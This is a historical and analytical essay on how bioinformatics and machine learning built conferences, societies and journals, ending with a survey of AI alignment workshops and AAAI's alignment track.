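Lawrence Hunter finished a doctorate in AI at Yale in 1988. His program helped to diagnose lung tumours, which he found depressing because nearly all the patients soon died regardless of the diagnosis. At the time, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was competing with the Department of Energy for control of the Human Genome Project, the effort to sequence all human DNA. The Department's laboratory at Los Alamos ran GenBank, and the NIH needed to show that it could do computing too. In March 1989 its National Library of Medicine hired Hunter as one of its first computer scientists.

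Hunter kept a database of AI researchers who were interested in molecular biology. In November 1991 he used it to invite people to a two-day workshop funded by the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Gibson (2012) interviewed Hunter and other founders for *The Roots of Bioinformatics in ISMB*, which lists 36 participants. Among them were Amos Bairoch, who created the protein database Swiss-Prot, and Christian Burks, first author of the GenBank article in CABIOS. Hunter remembers deciding that they needed a journal, a conference, a summer school and a scientific society, because "that's what a 'real field' has".

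Hunter was speaking twenty years later, but his remark is unusually direct evidence for Kuhn's suspicion that the trappings of a specialty had acquired a prestige of their own. The participants knew what a discipline was supposed to look like and made a list of its features. They also wanted to promote a particular approach. David Searls, another founder, says computer scientists were already studying algorithms for comparing strings of letters, and other groups were working on protein structure and evolutionary trees. He thought "the AI attitude" was missing, meaning symbolic processing, machine learning and databases.

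Hunter, Searls and Jude Shavlik ran the first ISMB at the National Library of Medicine in July 1993. Searls printed the programme on one sheet folded in three. Shavlik recalls at least a couple of hundred people and an overflow room. The second meeting nearly failed. By November 1993 the founders had discovered that their organiser in Seattle was planning a rival meeting for the month before theirs, and Russ Altman had to find a hall at Stanford at short notice.

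The organisers chose speakers as computer scientists do, by refereeing full papers and publishing the accepted ones in proceedings, whereas organisers of biology conferences usually invited most of the speakers. Peter Karp, who helped run the second and fifth meetings, thought refereeing was more open because anybody could submit an idea and reviewers would pick the best. Refereeing was also useful for a new field without famous figures to invite.

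The founders' emphasis on AI did not last. According to Alfonso Valencia, everyone realised at the 1995 meeting in Cambridge that the conference needed to focus more on biology. The organisers argued about its name until at least 1996. Hunter says they chose "Intelligent Systems" because they expected laboratory robots to be a large part of the subject, which did not happen.

Linial, Mesirov and colleagues (2008), in *ISMB 2008 Toronto*, give attendance from 1999. The table adds submissions and acceptance rates from Gibson.

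| Year | Place | People attending | Papers submitted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Bethesda | about 200 or more | 69 | 75% |
| 1999 | Heidelberg | 655 | 91 | 37% |
| 2000 | San Diego | 1,272 | 141 | 29% |
| 2001 | Copenhagen | 1,251 | 180 | 21% |
| 2002 | Edmonton | 1,624 | 207 | 20% |
| 2003 | Brisbane | 927 | 341 | 14% |
| 2004 | Glasgow | 2,136 | 492 | 14% |
| 2005 | Detroit | 1,731 | 428 | 13% |
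| 2006 | Fortaleza | 880 | 404 | 17% |
| 2007 | Vienna | 1,752 | 417 | 16% |

Attendance depended heavily on the location. It fell by almost half in Brisbane and again in Fortaleza, but researchers still submitted hundreds of papers, so submissions are probably a better guide to how much they valued the conference. The submission figures for 2003 and 2004 include short papers, which exaggerates the jump. The peak in Glasgow came partly because ISMB met there jointly with the European Conference on Computational Biology for the first time.

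Gibson treats the falling acceptance rate as a sign of growth, which is partly right. The organisers accepted 52 papers in 1993 and 48 in 2011, so many more people were competing for roughly the same number of places. But submissions had dropped to 258 by 2011, and the conference had added other ways to present work. Altman remembers following every talk in 1993 or 1994. By 2007 there were more than 150 talks in eight parallel tracks, and people from one specialty could no longer assume they would understand the basics of another.

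### A society to look after the money

The first few meetings made a surplus, which each year's organisers sent to the next by cheque. Hunter, Altman and Bourne (2007), in *The International Society for Computational Biology 10th Anniversary*, explain that the cheques became large enough to worry the organisers and their universities, so they needed an organisation with a bank account. ISCB formed officially on 18 June 1997, and its founders settled its basic rules and goals over a late-night dinner on a Greek beach during that year's ISMB. The society has organised the conference since 1998.

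Gribskov (2005), writing in *The ISCB* as the society's president, gave a loftier reason, the growing demand for a year-round community. The explanations are compatible, since the diners also discussed education, advocacy and travel support. But the story about the cheques explains why the society appeared when it did, and it treats the conference as the starting point. Hunter and colleagues call the meeting the new society's primary "product".

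ISCB had nearly 2,000 members in more than 50 countries in 2005 and, according to *The 15th ISCB Student Wikipedia Competition*, more than 4,100 by mid-2025. Membership is partly a measure of conference attendance, because non-members who paid the higher conference fee received a year's free membership (Lengauer, Morrison McKay and Rost, 2007, *ISMB/ECCB 2007*). Some of them may have had little interest in joining a society.

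### How the society and the conference acquired journals

The 1991 workshop had put a journal on its list, but the founders of ISMB did not have to start one because CABIOS already existed. Oxford University Press had published it since 1994. EKT's *Computer applications in the biosciences*, a Greek library record, dates the last issue under the old name to December 1997 and identifies *Bioinformatics* as its continuation. Hunter and colleagues note that as late as 1996 no journal had the word "bioinformatics" in its title. They describe *Bioinformatics* as a "fledgling" journal in 1998, although it continued a thirteen-year-old publication. The renaming replaced a description of a use for computers with the name of a field that by then had an annual conference and a society.

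In 1998 Altman arranged for *Bioinformatics* to become ISCB's official journal. Most of each member's fee went to Oxford University Press for a subscription, and the press paid the society royalties based on the journal's total subscription sales. The arrangement also made the society more visible and brought the journal more readers.

AAAI Press, the publishing arm of an AI association, issued the early ISMB proceedings. That suited computer scientists, who often value a paper in selective proceedings more highly than a journal article. Biologists publish their best work in journals, so a biologist with a good result had little reason to send it to ISMB. Søren Brunak, who chaired the 2001 meeting in Copenhagen, made the proceedings more valuable to biologists by moving them into *Bioinformatics*, so that papers accepted for the conference were also published as journal articles.

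Some differences between the two customs remained. Authors could not publish a proceedings paper again elsewhere. The proceedings had to be ready by May, so reviewers accepted or rejected a paper as it stood, whereas most journal articles go through revision first. In 2008 the organisers allowed revisions for some papers, which raised the acceptance rate slightly. In 2007 they had added a track for talks on work that had recently appeared in journals, which let biologists take part without giving up a publication in a journal they preferred. For the 2008 meeting they chose 61 of the 189 proposals for these talks.

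The society's agreement with Oxford University Press came up for renewal in 2004. After a heated debate, ISCB's board narrowly chose a new journal, *PLOS Computational Biology*, as its official journal instead. Its publisher, the non-profit Public Library of Science, makes articles free to read and charges authors a fee, which it can waive. The society gave up its royalties and received only one sponsored membership for each research article the journal published. Hunter and colleagues defend the choice on principle, since ISCB had long supported open software, and argue that income from meetings may be more reliable than income from journals. The three were not neutral, since all were past presidents of the society and Philip Bourne was also the new journal's editor-in-chief.

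*Bioinformatics* stopped being the society's official journal but kept publishing the conference papers, at least through 2008. This suggests that a leading journal does not need a society's endorsement once authors and readers rely on it. The episode also shows how loosely the field's institutions were connected, since the society ran the conference, one publisher printed its proceedings, and another produced the society's official journal.

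### From databases to posts

Shared data led to a profession in a series of steps. Once laboratories deposit their sequences in a common database, somebody has to check the entries and write programs to search them. The people who do this work face similar technical problems, even if some trained in physics and others in genetics or linguistics, so they have a reason to meet. A successful annual meeting produces money and a mailing list, and an organisation is needed to manage both. Meanwhile, employers want more people with these skills, and universities create degrees to train them.

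These steps overlapped. EMBL already had a department devoted to computational biology in the 1980s, before ISMB existed. The meetings also led to new tools. At ISMB in 1997, the geneticist Michael Ashburner presented a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do, but it "went down like a lead balloon". A year later, in a bar at the Montreal meeting, he and three colleagues agreed to build one for the fly, yeast and mouse databases. By 2011 their Gene Ontology covered more than 1,800 species, according to *International Society for Computational Biology Honors Michael Ashburner and Olga Troyanskaya*. A biologist who studies flies could now search for mouse genes with a similar function without first learning another group's terms.

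Training in bioinformatics came late. In 1996 fewer than half a dozen programmes offered a doctorate in the field, and the NIH had not yet funded any institutional training programme in it. That June *Science* reported that companies were competing so hard for the few skilled people that universities might not find enough teachers. So the jobs that Mullins expected a specialty to have came first, many of them in industry, and universities then tried to train people to fill them.

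Searls told Gibson that the field had started without standard curricula, good journals or a regular meeting, and had acquired them "one by one". He considers bioinformatics an authentic scientific field partly because students now know what they need to learn. This would put it ahead of cognitive science, whose departments had no agreed curriculum in 2019. But this is his impression, and he helped to found the conference. Nobody appears to have compared bioinformatics programmes as Núñez and colleagues compared those in cognitive science.

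### Discipline or service

Many people inside the field doubted that these institutions had made it independent. In *Inscribing a Discipline*, the sociologists Lewis and Bartlett (2013) used interviews from two British projects carried out between 2004 and 2008, one with 10 interviews at a single university and the other with 31 interviews with researchers at five universities. They found a persistent disagreement about whether bioinformatics was a research discipline or a technical service for biologists with data to analyse.

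One reason to call bioinformatics a service is that it depends on laboratory biologists for its data. Biologists in the "wet lab" turn living material into data, and bioinformaticians turn those data into something that others can interpret. Lewis and Bartlett think this dependence separates bioinformatics from other specialties within biology, most of which produce their own data. One research fellow in bioinformatics told them that it could not be a separate discipline because it was "a subset of every discipline".

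Biologists also controlled much of the money. A biologist who was a senior manager at a funding council described review panels that saw no experiments in bioinformatics proposals and asked why they should pay for work that wasn't biology. In the United States, Shavlik sat on an NIH panel where other reviewers wanted the NSF to pay for new algorithms, and the NIH to pay only once the computation worked. A biologist might reasonably want to spend a biology budget on biology, but if computer science panels also regard the work as too applied, a researcher who develops methods for biology may have trouble getting a grant from either.

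Those who call bioinformatics a discipline reply that it has research problems of its own. Ouzounis and Valencia say that it took shape in the 1980s with "its own problems and achievements". Altman counts inventing a method that a project needs as research, and the inventor as a colleague. He considers running existing software on somebody's data a service, and does not think the person who does it should expect equal standing. Lewis and Bartlett interviewed a reader in bioinformatics who made nearly the same distinction, saying that only entirely new statistical, computational or mathematical approaches made the field a discipline.

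This is a sensible answer, but it divides the field. Some researchers at one university had started to call people who developed tools "bioinformaticists" and people who used them "bioinformaticians". The man who offered these definitions thought the users far outnumbered the developers. A doctoral student who wanted to develop software complained that biologists kept asking him to find genes for them. Developers could thus claim that their own work was a discipline while agreeing that most of their colleagues provided a service.

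The founders of ISMB had already argued about this when they named the conference. Searls says they chose "for" rather than "and" molecular biology because they meant computer science in the service of biology. Richard Lathrop, another early organiser, calls computation "a handmaiden" to molecular biology. Altman objects to any talk of service because he thinks it demeans the profession. Gibson tries to reconcile these views by distinguishing methods that serve biological data from scientists who serve biologists. This distinction resolves most of the disagreement about the name, but it does not help a bioinformatician whose head of department is a biologist who expects quick results.

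Lewis and Bartlett hold that institutional power, rather than intellectual coherence, defines a discipline. By that definition, bioinformatics was in a weak position, because it had journals and a society but too little influence over grants and senior appointments. It has a stronger case under a definition based on problems, standards, training and jobs. Bioinformatics had distinctive problems by the 1970s, and refereed papers and doctorates by the 1990s. It is doubtful whether it meets the jobs criterion, because a bioinformatician can have a secure job and still depend on biologists for data and promotion.

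The interviews are also a limited sample. They were with academics at research-intensive British universities, most of whom worked on genomics, and the last took place in 2008. Lathrop believes that biologists have since become much more enthusiastic about computation. But Milton Corn, who ran the National Library of Medicine's grants programme when ISMB began, still called the relationship between the two fields "uneasy" in 2012. He thought this was because biologists tended to see computer scientists as useful toolmakers and computer scientists were often naive about how complicated biology is.

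### Demand and theory

Outside demand explains most of the growth. *Concepts historical milestones and the central place of bioinformatics in modern biology*, a European history, attributes the discipline to researchers' need to access and analyse data that were piling up at an alarming rate. Needleman and Wunsch published their method in 1970, and researchers had defined many of the central problems within a few years. A conference and a society came about twenty years later, when governments were paying for genomes and companies were hiring anyone who could analyse them. This timing suggests that agreement on problems and methods was not enough to produce institutions without outside demand.

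Like *Cognitive Science*, ISMB outlasted the approach that its founders shared. They agreed on the promise of symbolic AI for biology, but this agreement had weakened by the time the conference grew large. When Shavlik looked back on the methods that had made a big impact at ISMB, he named hidden Markov models, support vector machines and Bayesian networks, which rely mainly on statistics rather than on rules written by a programmer.

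Bioinformaticians still needed some agreement. They used the same databases, so a researcher with a new way of aligning sequences could run it on the same proteins as everyone else. Sequence alignment also resembles the mature kind of paradigm in Kuhn's Postscript, since it kept supplying solvable puzzles. Reviewers could judge a paper on alignment without settling what kind of science bioinformatics was. Demand alone might have produced only many programmers in biology departments, but common data and problems gave them something to publish for one another.

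Because demand came from outside the field, outsiders also controlled much of its agenda. Hunter observes that in 2001 his colleagues considered sequence analysis a solved problem and had moved on to microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. By 2012 new machines were producing DNA sequences cheaply and in much shorter pieces, the old algorithms could not handle the output, and sequence analysis was a leading problem again. Ouzounis (2012) wrote in *Rise and Demise of Bioinformatics?* that the field had grown "perhaps to a point beyond recognition" and might need to be redefined. Biologists in more and more specialties were using its methods, which made bioinformatics more important but gave young biologists less reason to join a separate profession.

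## Machine learning: a field that publishes in conferences

The computer scientists who founded ISMB refereed full papers for the conference because this was already the custom in their field. Machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data, relies heavily on this custom. Its most prestigious general venues are three annual conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Many alignment researchers trained in machine learning and use its methods, so its customs are a fairer standard for them than those of chemistry.

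### From deadline to proceedings

A conference handles all its papers in one batch. Authors upload anonymous papers by a fixed deadline. Reviewers read the titles and abstracts and bid for the papers they would like to review. Because there can be thousands of papers, too many to match by hand, software assigns them using the bids and each reviewer's past publications. It excludes reviewers with a conflict of interest, such as a recent co-author. Bidding also gives a dishonest reviewer a way to get a friend's paper, and NeurIPS acknowledges that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years.

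Several reviewers score each paper and write comments, and the authors then have a short period to write a reply, called the rebuttal. They can clear up a misunderstanding or add a small experiment, but they cannot redo the study. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, reads the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across groups, and the conference's chairs settle the final list. Accepted papers go into the proceedings. A rejected paper usually goes to the next suitable conference, where new reviewers assess it from scratch.

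AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, set its 2026 submission deadline for 21 May, its decisions for 16 July and its meeting for 12 October. Authors wait eight weeks for a decision and present their work less than five months after the deadline. NeurIPS took about four months to reach decisions in 2025. Journals used to be much slower. In a 1999 memo quoted in *Time for computer science to grow up* (Fortnow, 2009), the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science departments, put the time to print at seven months for a conference and one to two years for a journal.

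Some journals have since caught up on speed. Robertson, in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, examined 4,865 papers at Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which opened in 2022. The median time from a paper's third review to the decision was about six and a half weeks. This excludes the wait for the reviews, but the whole process could still compare well with NeurIPS's. A conference's remaining advantage is that authors know in advance when they will get a decision. Its disadvantage is that its reviewers, unlike a journal's, have little room to ask for a substantial revision and look at the paper again.

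### The argument of 2009

Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, traces the preference for conferences to the field's youth. Computer science developed from the 1950s on, when researchers could fly to a meeting in a few hours, and it had no long-established journals. Researchers needed quick review, and conferences could provide it and bring people together. In its memo, the Computing Research Association then told universities that conferences were superior "in those dimensions that count most". The association cited their speed, the chance to present work to peers, and the four or five evaluations each paper received, compared with two or three at a journal.

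*Roots of publication delay*, a letter to the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, observes that the best computer science conferences had come to accept a smaller share of papers and attract more citations than the corresponding journals. Professors from other departments therefore accepted conference papers as the main evidence when computer scientists came up for tenure.

In May 2009, Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, questioned whether computer scientists were right to publish mainly in conferences. He argued that conference committees had too little time to referee papers carefully, and that only a small fraction of the papers later went to a journal that would referee them properly. He also doubted that the need for speed justified conference publishing, because physicists already posted preprints online and *Science* typically reached a decision in two months.

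Fortnow went further in the magazine that August. He accepted that committees usually recognise the best and the worst papers, but thought their choices among the many solid papers in between were often arbitrary. Because committees settle hard cases by consensus, he expected them to prefer safe, technical papers to new ideas. Organisers also kept conferences small to preserve their prestige, so researchers founded more for the remaining papers. Theoretical computer science had about a dozen conferences in the United States alone. Few drew many people apart from their own authors, so conferences that served as journals no longer brought the community together.

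One proposal was that conferences should meet less often, accept every reasonable paper and stop publishing proceedings, while online archives spread results and journals judged them. Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*, proposed a different division of labour, in which conferences would still spread new work quickly.

Fortnow's most striking evidence is that nearly half the winners of the Gödel Prize, which honours papers in theoretical computer science, were initially rejected by the top conferences or never appeared there. But this figure includes papers that may never have been submitted to those conferences. His account of the incentives is more persuasive, because a committee with a fixed number of places and a few weeks to fill them will find it hard to take a chance on an unusual paper. Grudin, in *Technology, Conferences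 and Community*, thought the dispute was mainly about computer scientists' sense of community.

### What citations can settle

Citation studies seem to support both sides. In *The Role of Conference Publications in CS*, Franceschet (2010) searched for papers on ten popular computer science topics. Conference papers made up 78 per cent of the results but received only 33 per cent of the citations, averaging 0.71 citations each against 5.41 for journal articles. He concluded that authors who wanted influence should write fewer, more polished papers for journals. However, about 65 per cent of the publications by winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, were conference papers.

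In *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, Vrettas and Sanderson used a larger sample of 195,513 conference papers and 108,600 journal papers from 2007 to 2011. They also sorted the venues by quality, using grades assigned by Australian academics. The table shows the average number of citations for papers of at least five pages.

| Grade of venue | Journal papers | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
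| A* (elite) | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| A | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| C | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| All grades | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Elite conferences did better than elite journals, but weak conferences did worse than weak journals. Computer scientists had contributed 1,489 of the 1,952 conferences on the Australian list, which covered all academic fields, and most of theirs had the lowest grade.

Vrettas and Sanderson attribute Franceschet's low figures to his use of Web of Science, which covers journals better than conferences. His own data support this. Two-thirds of the citations to conference papers came from other conference papers, so a database that missed many conference papers would undercount citations to them the most.

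Neither study can show that publishing at an elite conference makes a paper more influential, because elite conferences also attract stronger papers. Averages also can't show whether committees treat mid-ranked papers fairly. But the grades do explain why ambitious authors in every subfield of computer science have little reason to hold work back for a journal if they can get it into an elite conference.

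### A journal that changed owners

Machine learning does have journals, but the important ones began as attempts to fix how existing venues worked. In 2000 the field's leading journal was *Machine Learning*, published by the Dutch company Kluwer, which charged libraries $1,050 a year and individuals $120. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) that year so that anyone could read its articles online for free. According to JMLR, some of its first papers came from authors who moved their articles over from *Machine Learning*.

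Members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board began to resign in July 2001, and on 8 October forty of them made their resignations public. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom later became prominent in AI safety. The signatories accepted that a commercial publisher had been useful fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily. But the internet could now carry an article anywhere, and they saw little benefit in a publisher that made money by restricting access. They asked researchers to treat JMLR as the field's flagship journal.

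Kluwer and the journal's executive editor disputed part of this account. Holte (2001), in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer*, objected that the letter somewhat misrepresented the online availability of articles. Kluwer (2001) stated that it posted accepted papers free on the journal's website and encouraged authors to post them on their own sites. But a November 2001 *Boston Globe* article, reproduced by JMLR, reported that Kluwer had changed its restrictive policy on authors' websites only after the resignations. Kluwer seems to have conceded much of what the board wanted, but too late to prevent the resignations.

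Holte told the *Globe* that a flagship journal needed a record of attracting highly cited papers, not just famous editors. Shai Ben-David, a board member who stayed, worried that an online journal with unlimited space might accept too many papers. JMLR nevertheless came first among 74 AI journals in the citation rankings for 2002. It had no paid staff, and the *Globe* found that fewer than 100 subscribers had bought the printed edition. But the field's authors and reviewers had moved to JMLR, and Kaelbling described them as "the same people doing the same work".

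Counting journals would therefore have been a poor way to follow machine learning in these years, because the number rose by one while the community and its standards stayed much the same. Even so, the people who resigned credited the old journal's board, which had gradually come to include every approach to machine learning, with contributing greatly to their "sense of intellectual unity and community".

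In 2007, JMLR also began to publish conference proceedings online, in a series now called Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. The journal itself received about 30 submissions a month in 2013 and well over 100 a month by 2021 (Schölkopf, 2021, *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*). NeurIPS alone received 9,467 submissions in 2020. JMLR could be the flagship journal of machine learning even though most researchers sent their best work elsewhere.

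### A journal for papers that conferences turn away

TMLR, a sister journal to JMLR, came out of dissatisfaction with conference review. *TMLR is now accepting submissions* (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022) announced its opening on 24 March 2022. The journal takes the kind of short papers usually sent to conferences, but accepts submissions all year apart from a winter break. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* base the decision on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether at least some readers would want to know the findings. Reviewers do not have to guess whether a paper will be important, and one that meets both criteria should be accepted even if its contribution is modest.

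This removes the competition for places that Fortnow blamed for arbitrary decisions, though the journal still has to find reviewers. Hadsell and colleagues started with more than 150 editors and 1,500 reviewers, and calculated that this group could handle 150 submissions a month. If more arrived, they planned to pause submissions rather than give each reviewer more papers. By late 2024 the journal was receiving about 150 submissions a month and had published more than 908 papers that year, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024).

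Researchers who publish in a journal may still want to present at a conference. In October 2025 TMLR joined a scheme that lets them present their journal papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 papers for its journal track, 64 from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from *Annals of Statistics*. The journals have already certified these papers, and the authors go to the conference for an audience.

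One journal in the JMLR family does serve a subfield. DMLR, the Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research, is for people who study and build the datasets that models learn from. It grew out of several years of discussion among neighbouring communities. Its founders also complained about existing venues, so the wish to establish a distinct subfield was not the only reason for the journal. Still, DMLR shows that researchers in a subfield of machine learning can want their own journal and succeed in creating it.

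### How fairness research got its own conference

Fairness research took a route more typical of the field. Its topics include whether programs that help make decisions about people treat some groups worse than others. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop at NeurIPS called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. The workshop ran each year until 2018, usually alongside a larger conference.

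By then the workshop's subject had a well-known puzzle. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its makers replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both complaints and defences of this kind can be correct, using an identity that holds for any such tool:

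FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people marked high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly marks as high-risk. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another reoffend, and PPV is 80 per cent and FNR is 30 per cent for both groups. The tool will then wrongly mark 17.5 per cent of the non-reoffenders in the first group and about 4.4 per cent in the second. Unless the tool is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, its designers cannot make all three measures equal across the groups.

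The result gave people who disagreed about fairness the common problem of deciding which kinds of equality matter most in a given case. In February 2018 the community held its first stand-alone conference, FAT*, in New York. Its proceedings contained fewer than twenty papers and appeared in the series that JMLR had started. In one paper, "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Others repeated this kind of audit on other products.

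The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest learned society in computing, took on the conference in 2019, and the conference has been called FAccT since 2021. By 2022 it was publishing well over a hundred papers a year. Fairness researchers thus gained a regular meeting, reviewed proceedings and a learned society's backing in about five years, without founding a journal. The order of events also bears on whether meetings are a symptom or a cause of agreement in a field. The workshop began two years before Chouldechova's result and the conference came after it, so the early meetings may have helped to create the agreement that made a separate conference worthwhile.

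Other specialist conferences have followed. AIES, which also began in 2018, covers alignment and the oversight of AI systems, along with law, labour and philosophy. SaTML, which the engineering society IEEE has sponsored since 2023, covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. COLM, founded in 2024, is for research on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Alignment researchers have mostly continued to hold workshops rather than conferences of their own.

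AIES also has an unusual rule that lets authors publish only a one-page abstract in its proceedings and link to the full paper elsewhere, so they can still submit the paper to a journal that refuses previously published work. The rule shows the limits of the conference system, since computer scientists have little need of it but a philosopher or lawyer may not submit without it.

### Too many papers

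The conferences are now much larger than the ones Vardi and Fortnow complained about. NeurIPS drew 1,354 people in 2010. In 2025 its main track received 21,575 submissions, more than twice as many as in 2020, and accepted 5,290, or 24.52 per cent, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Authors withdrew more than a quarter of the papers before a decision.

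Many researchers review for several conferences, so four reviews may be only part of their load. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio describes his group facing a deadline roughly every two months. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, report that many authors had received late or poor reviews, and that bad communication delayed the search for emergency reviewers. They thought these problems threatened the conference's long-term survival.

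Size also makes it harder to apply one standard. NeurIPS had 1,985 area chairs in 2025, each of whom saw a tiny part of the submissions. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, Mao describes handling seven papers, four of which had high scores from every reviewer, though the conference usually accepts only between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. A chair with a group like this cannot tell whether the papers are unusually good or the reviewers unusually generous. The 240 senior area chairs, who each oversaw about 90 papers, had to sort out such differences.

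Some reviewers use AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. The company benefits from alarming figures, and detectors make mistakes, but even half that share would be thousands of reviews. GenReview, a dataset whose abstract TMLR (2025) circulated, gives some idea of the quality of AI reviews. It contains 81,000 reviews that a language model wrote of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2025, using prompts that asked for a positive, negative or neutral review. The reviews showed bias, and the model did not always follow reviewing instructions. Its ratings agreed with the conference's decisions only for accepted papers, so they would be a poor guide to which papers to reject.

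AI also makes papers easier to write. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel suggests a separate venue where AI systems would review AI-generated papers within minutes, for a small fee. Acceptance there would mean only that a paper met the basic requirements of research. This could keep some weak papers away from human reviewers, if authors accepted a venue with so little prestige.

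Preprint servers face the same pressure. In October 2025 arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their preprints, tightened its practice for computer-science review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view. Authors must now show that a journal or conference has accepted the paper after peer review. arXiv said its moderators were receiving too many of these papers, partly because AI had made them easy to produce. Ordinary research papers are exempt. But arXiv generally does not count workshop review as sufficient, so a subfield that develops its arguments in workshops can no longer rely on arXiv to circulate them early.

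Researchers are responding by adding venues. NeurIPS will meet in Sydney in December 2026, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). The ACM has started a group of AI journals, including *ACM Transactions on AI Security and Privacy*, whose subject overlaps with AI safety. The ACM already published 36 technical journals in 2009, when conferences dominated the field, so one more is only modest evidence that a subfield has matured, and submissions over the next few years will be better evidence.

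### What a missing journal can tell us

In machine learning, the lack of a specialist journal is very weak evidence about a subfield. The clearest case is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The journal *Neural Networks* had existed since 1988, but the researchers who wanted a new venue for deep learning founded a conference, ICLR, in 2013. Deep learning went on to dominate machine learning, and someone who looked only at journals in the 2010s would have missed this change.

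A more informative test is whether a subfield can sustain a selective conference of its own or regularly get papers into the main tracks of the general ones. A subfield that has done neither after many years may have trouble persuading outsiders that its problems matter, or its members may disagree about what good work looks like. It may also lack its own conference because the general ones serve it well enough that nobody wants another.

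The lack of a journal is more informative about work that general reviewers cannot easily judge. Alignment researchers who run a sound experiment on how a language model behaves can submit it to NeurIPS or TMLR, whatever their subfield is called. Those who write a long philosophical argument or a speculative piece of mathematics about future AI systems have fewer options, and an employer in philosophy or mathematics may give little credit for a conference paper.

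## Alignment workshops and tracks at machine-learning conferences

A workshop on fairness research grew into a conference within four years. Alignment researchers also held workshops in this period, but most ended or changed hosts before growing into anything larger. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, added a special track on alignment to its annual meeting. This track is the closest alignment has come to a permanent place at a big conference.

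### Permission for one year

To hold a workshop, a few researchers agree on a subject, line up speakers, draft a schedule and a plan for reviewing papers, and send the proposal to the host conference. The conference has a limited number of rooms, so its workshop chairs choose among the proposals. Approval covers only that year's meeting, so organisers who want to run the workshop again must reapply. They are volunteers and rely on the conference for the venue, registration and most of the audience.

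Workshops review papers quickly. In 2022 AISafety, a workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), set a deadline of 20 May for full papers and promised decisions by 3 June. Two or three members of its programme committee reviewed each paper in those two weeks. Reviewing at NeurIPS takes about four months.

Most workshops are not archival, but the organisers of AISafety and its sister workshop at AAAI, SafeAI, publish the workshops' papers in CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series that does not remove published papers. Authors keep the copyright, so publishing there is closer to posting a preprint than to publishing in a journal.

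This arrangement leaves a workshop with little that lasts. The first ISMB meetings produced a surplus, and the need for somewhere to keep it led to a society. A workshop's registration fees go to the host conference, so its organisers have no surplus to keep. They also have no staff or membership list, and a series can end because two people change jobs or because the chairs prefer other proposals. The workshop's date also depends on the host. *The IJCAI-PRICAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2020) introduces the second AISafety workshop, which took place in January 2021 because the pandemic had delayed the host conference.

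### The main series

The table lists the main workshops on alignment or AI safety more broadly, with AAAI's special track for comparison. A dash means the table gives no figure.

| Series | Host and years | Organisers | Papers submitted and accepted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence | NeurIPS 2017 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt and others | – | One edition |
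| SafeAI | AAAI, 2019 to 2023 | Huáscar Espinoza, José Hernández-Orallo, Xiaowei Huang and others | 44 and 25 in 2021; 48 and 28 in 2023 | Apparently lapsed after five editions |
| AISafety | IJCAI, 2019 to 2024 | Largely the SafeAI team | 11 and 8 in 2024 | Recurred until at least 2024 |
| ML Safety | NeurIPS 2022 | Dan Hendrycks and others | – | One edition |
| SoLaR (Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research) | NeurIPS 2023 and 2024, COLM 2025 | Usman Anwar, David Krueger and others | – | Recurred, with a change of host |
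| Mechanistic Interpretability | ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 | Fazl Barez, Neel Nanda and others | – | Recurred, with a change of host |
| Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment | ICML 2024 and 2025 | – | – | Recurred |
| Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | ICLR 2025 | Hua Shen and others | – | Too recent to judge |
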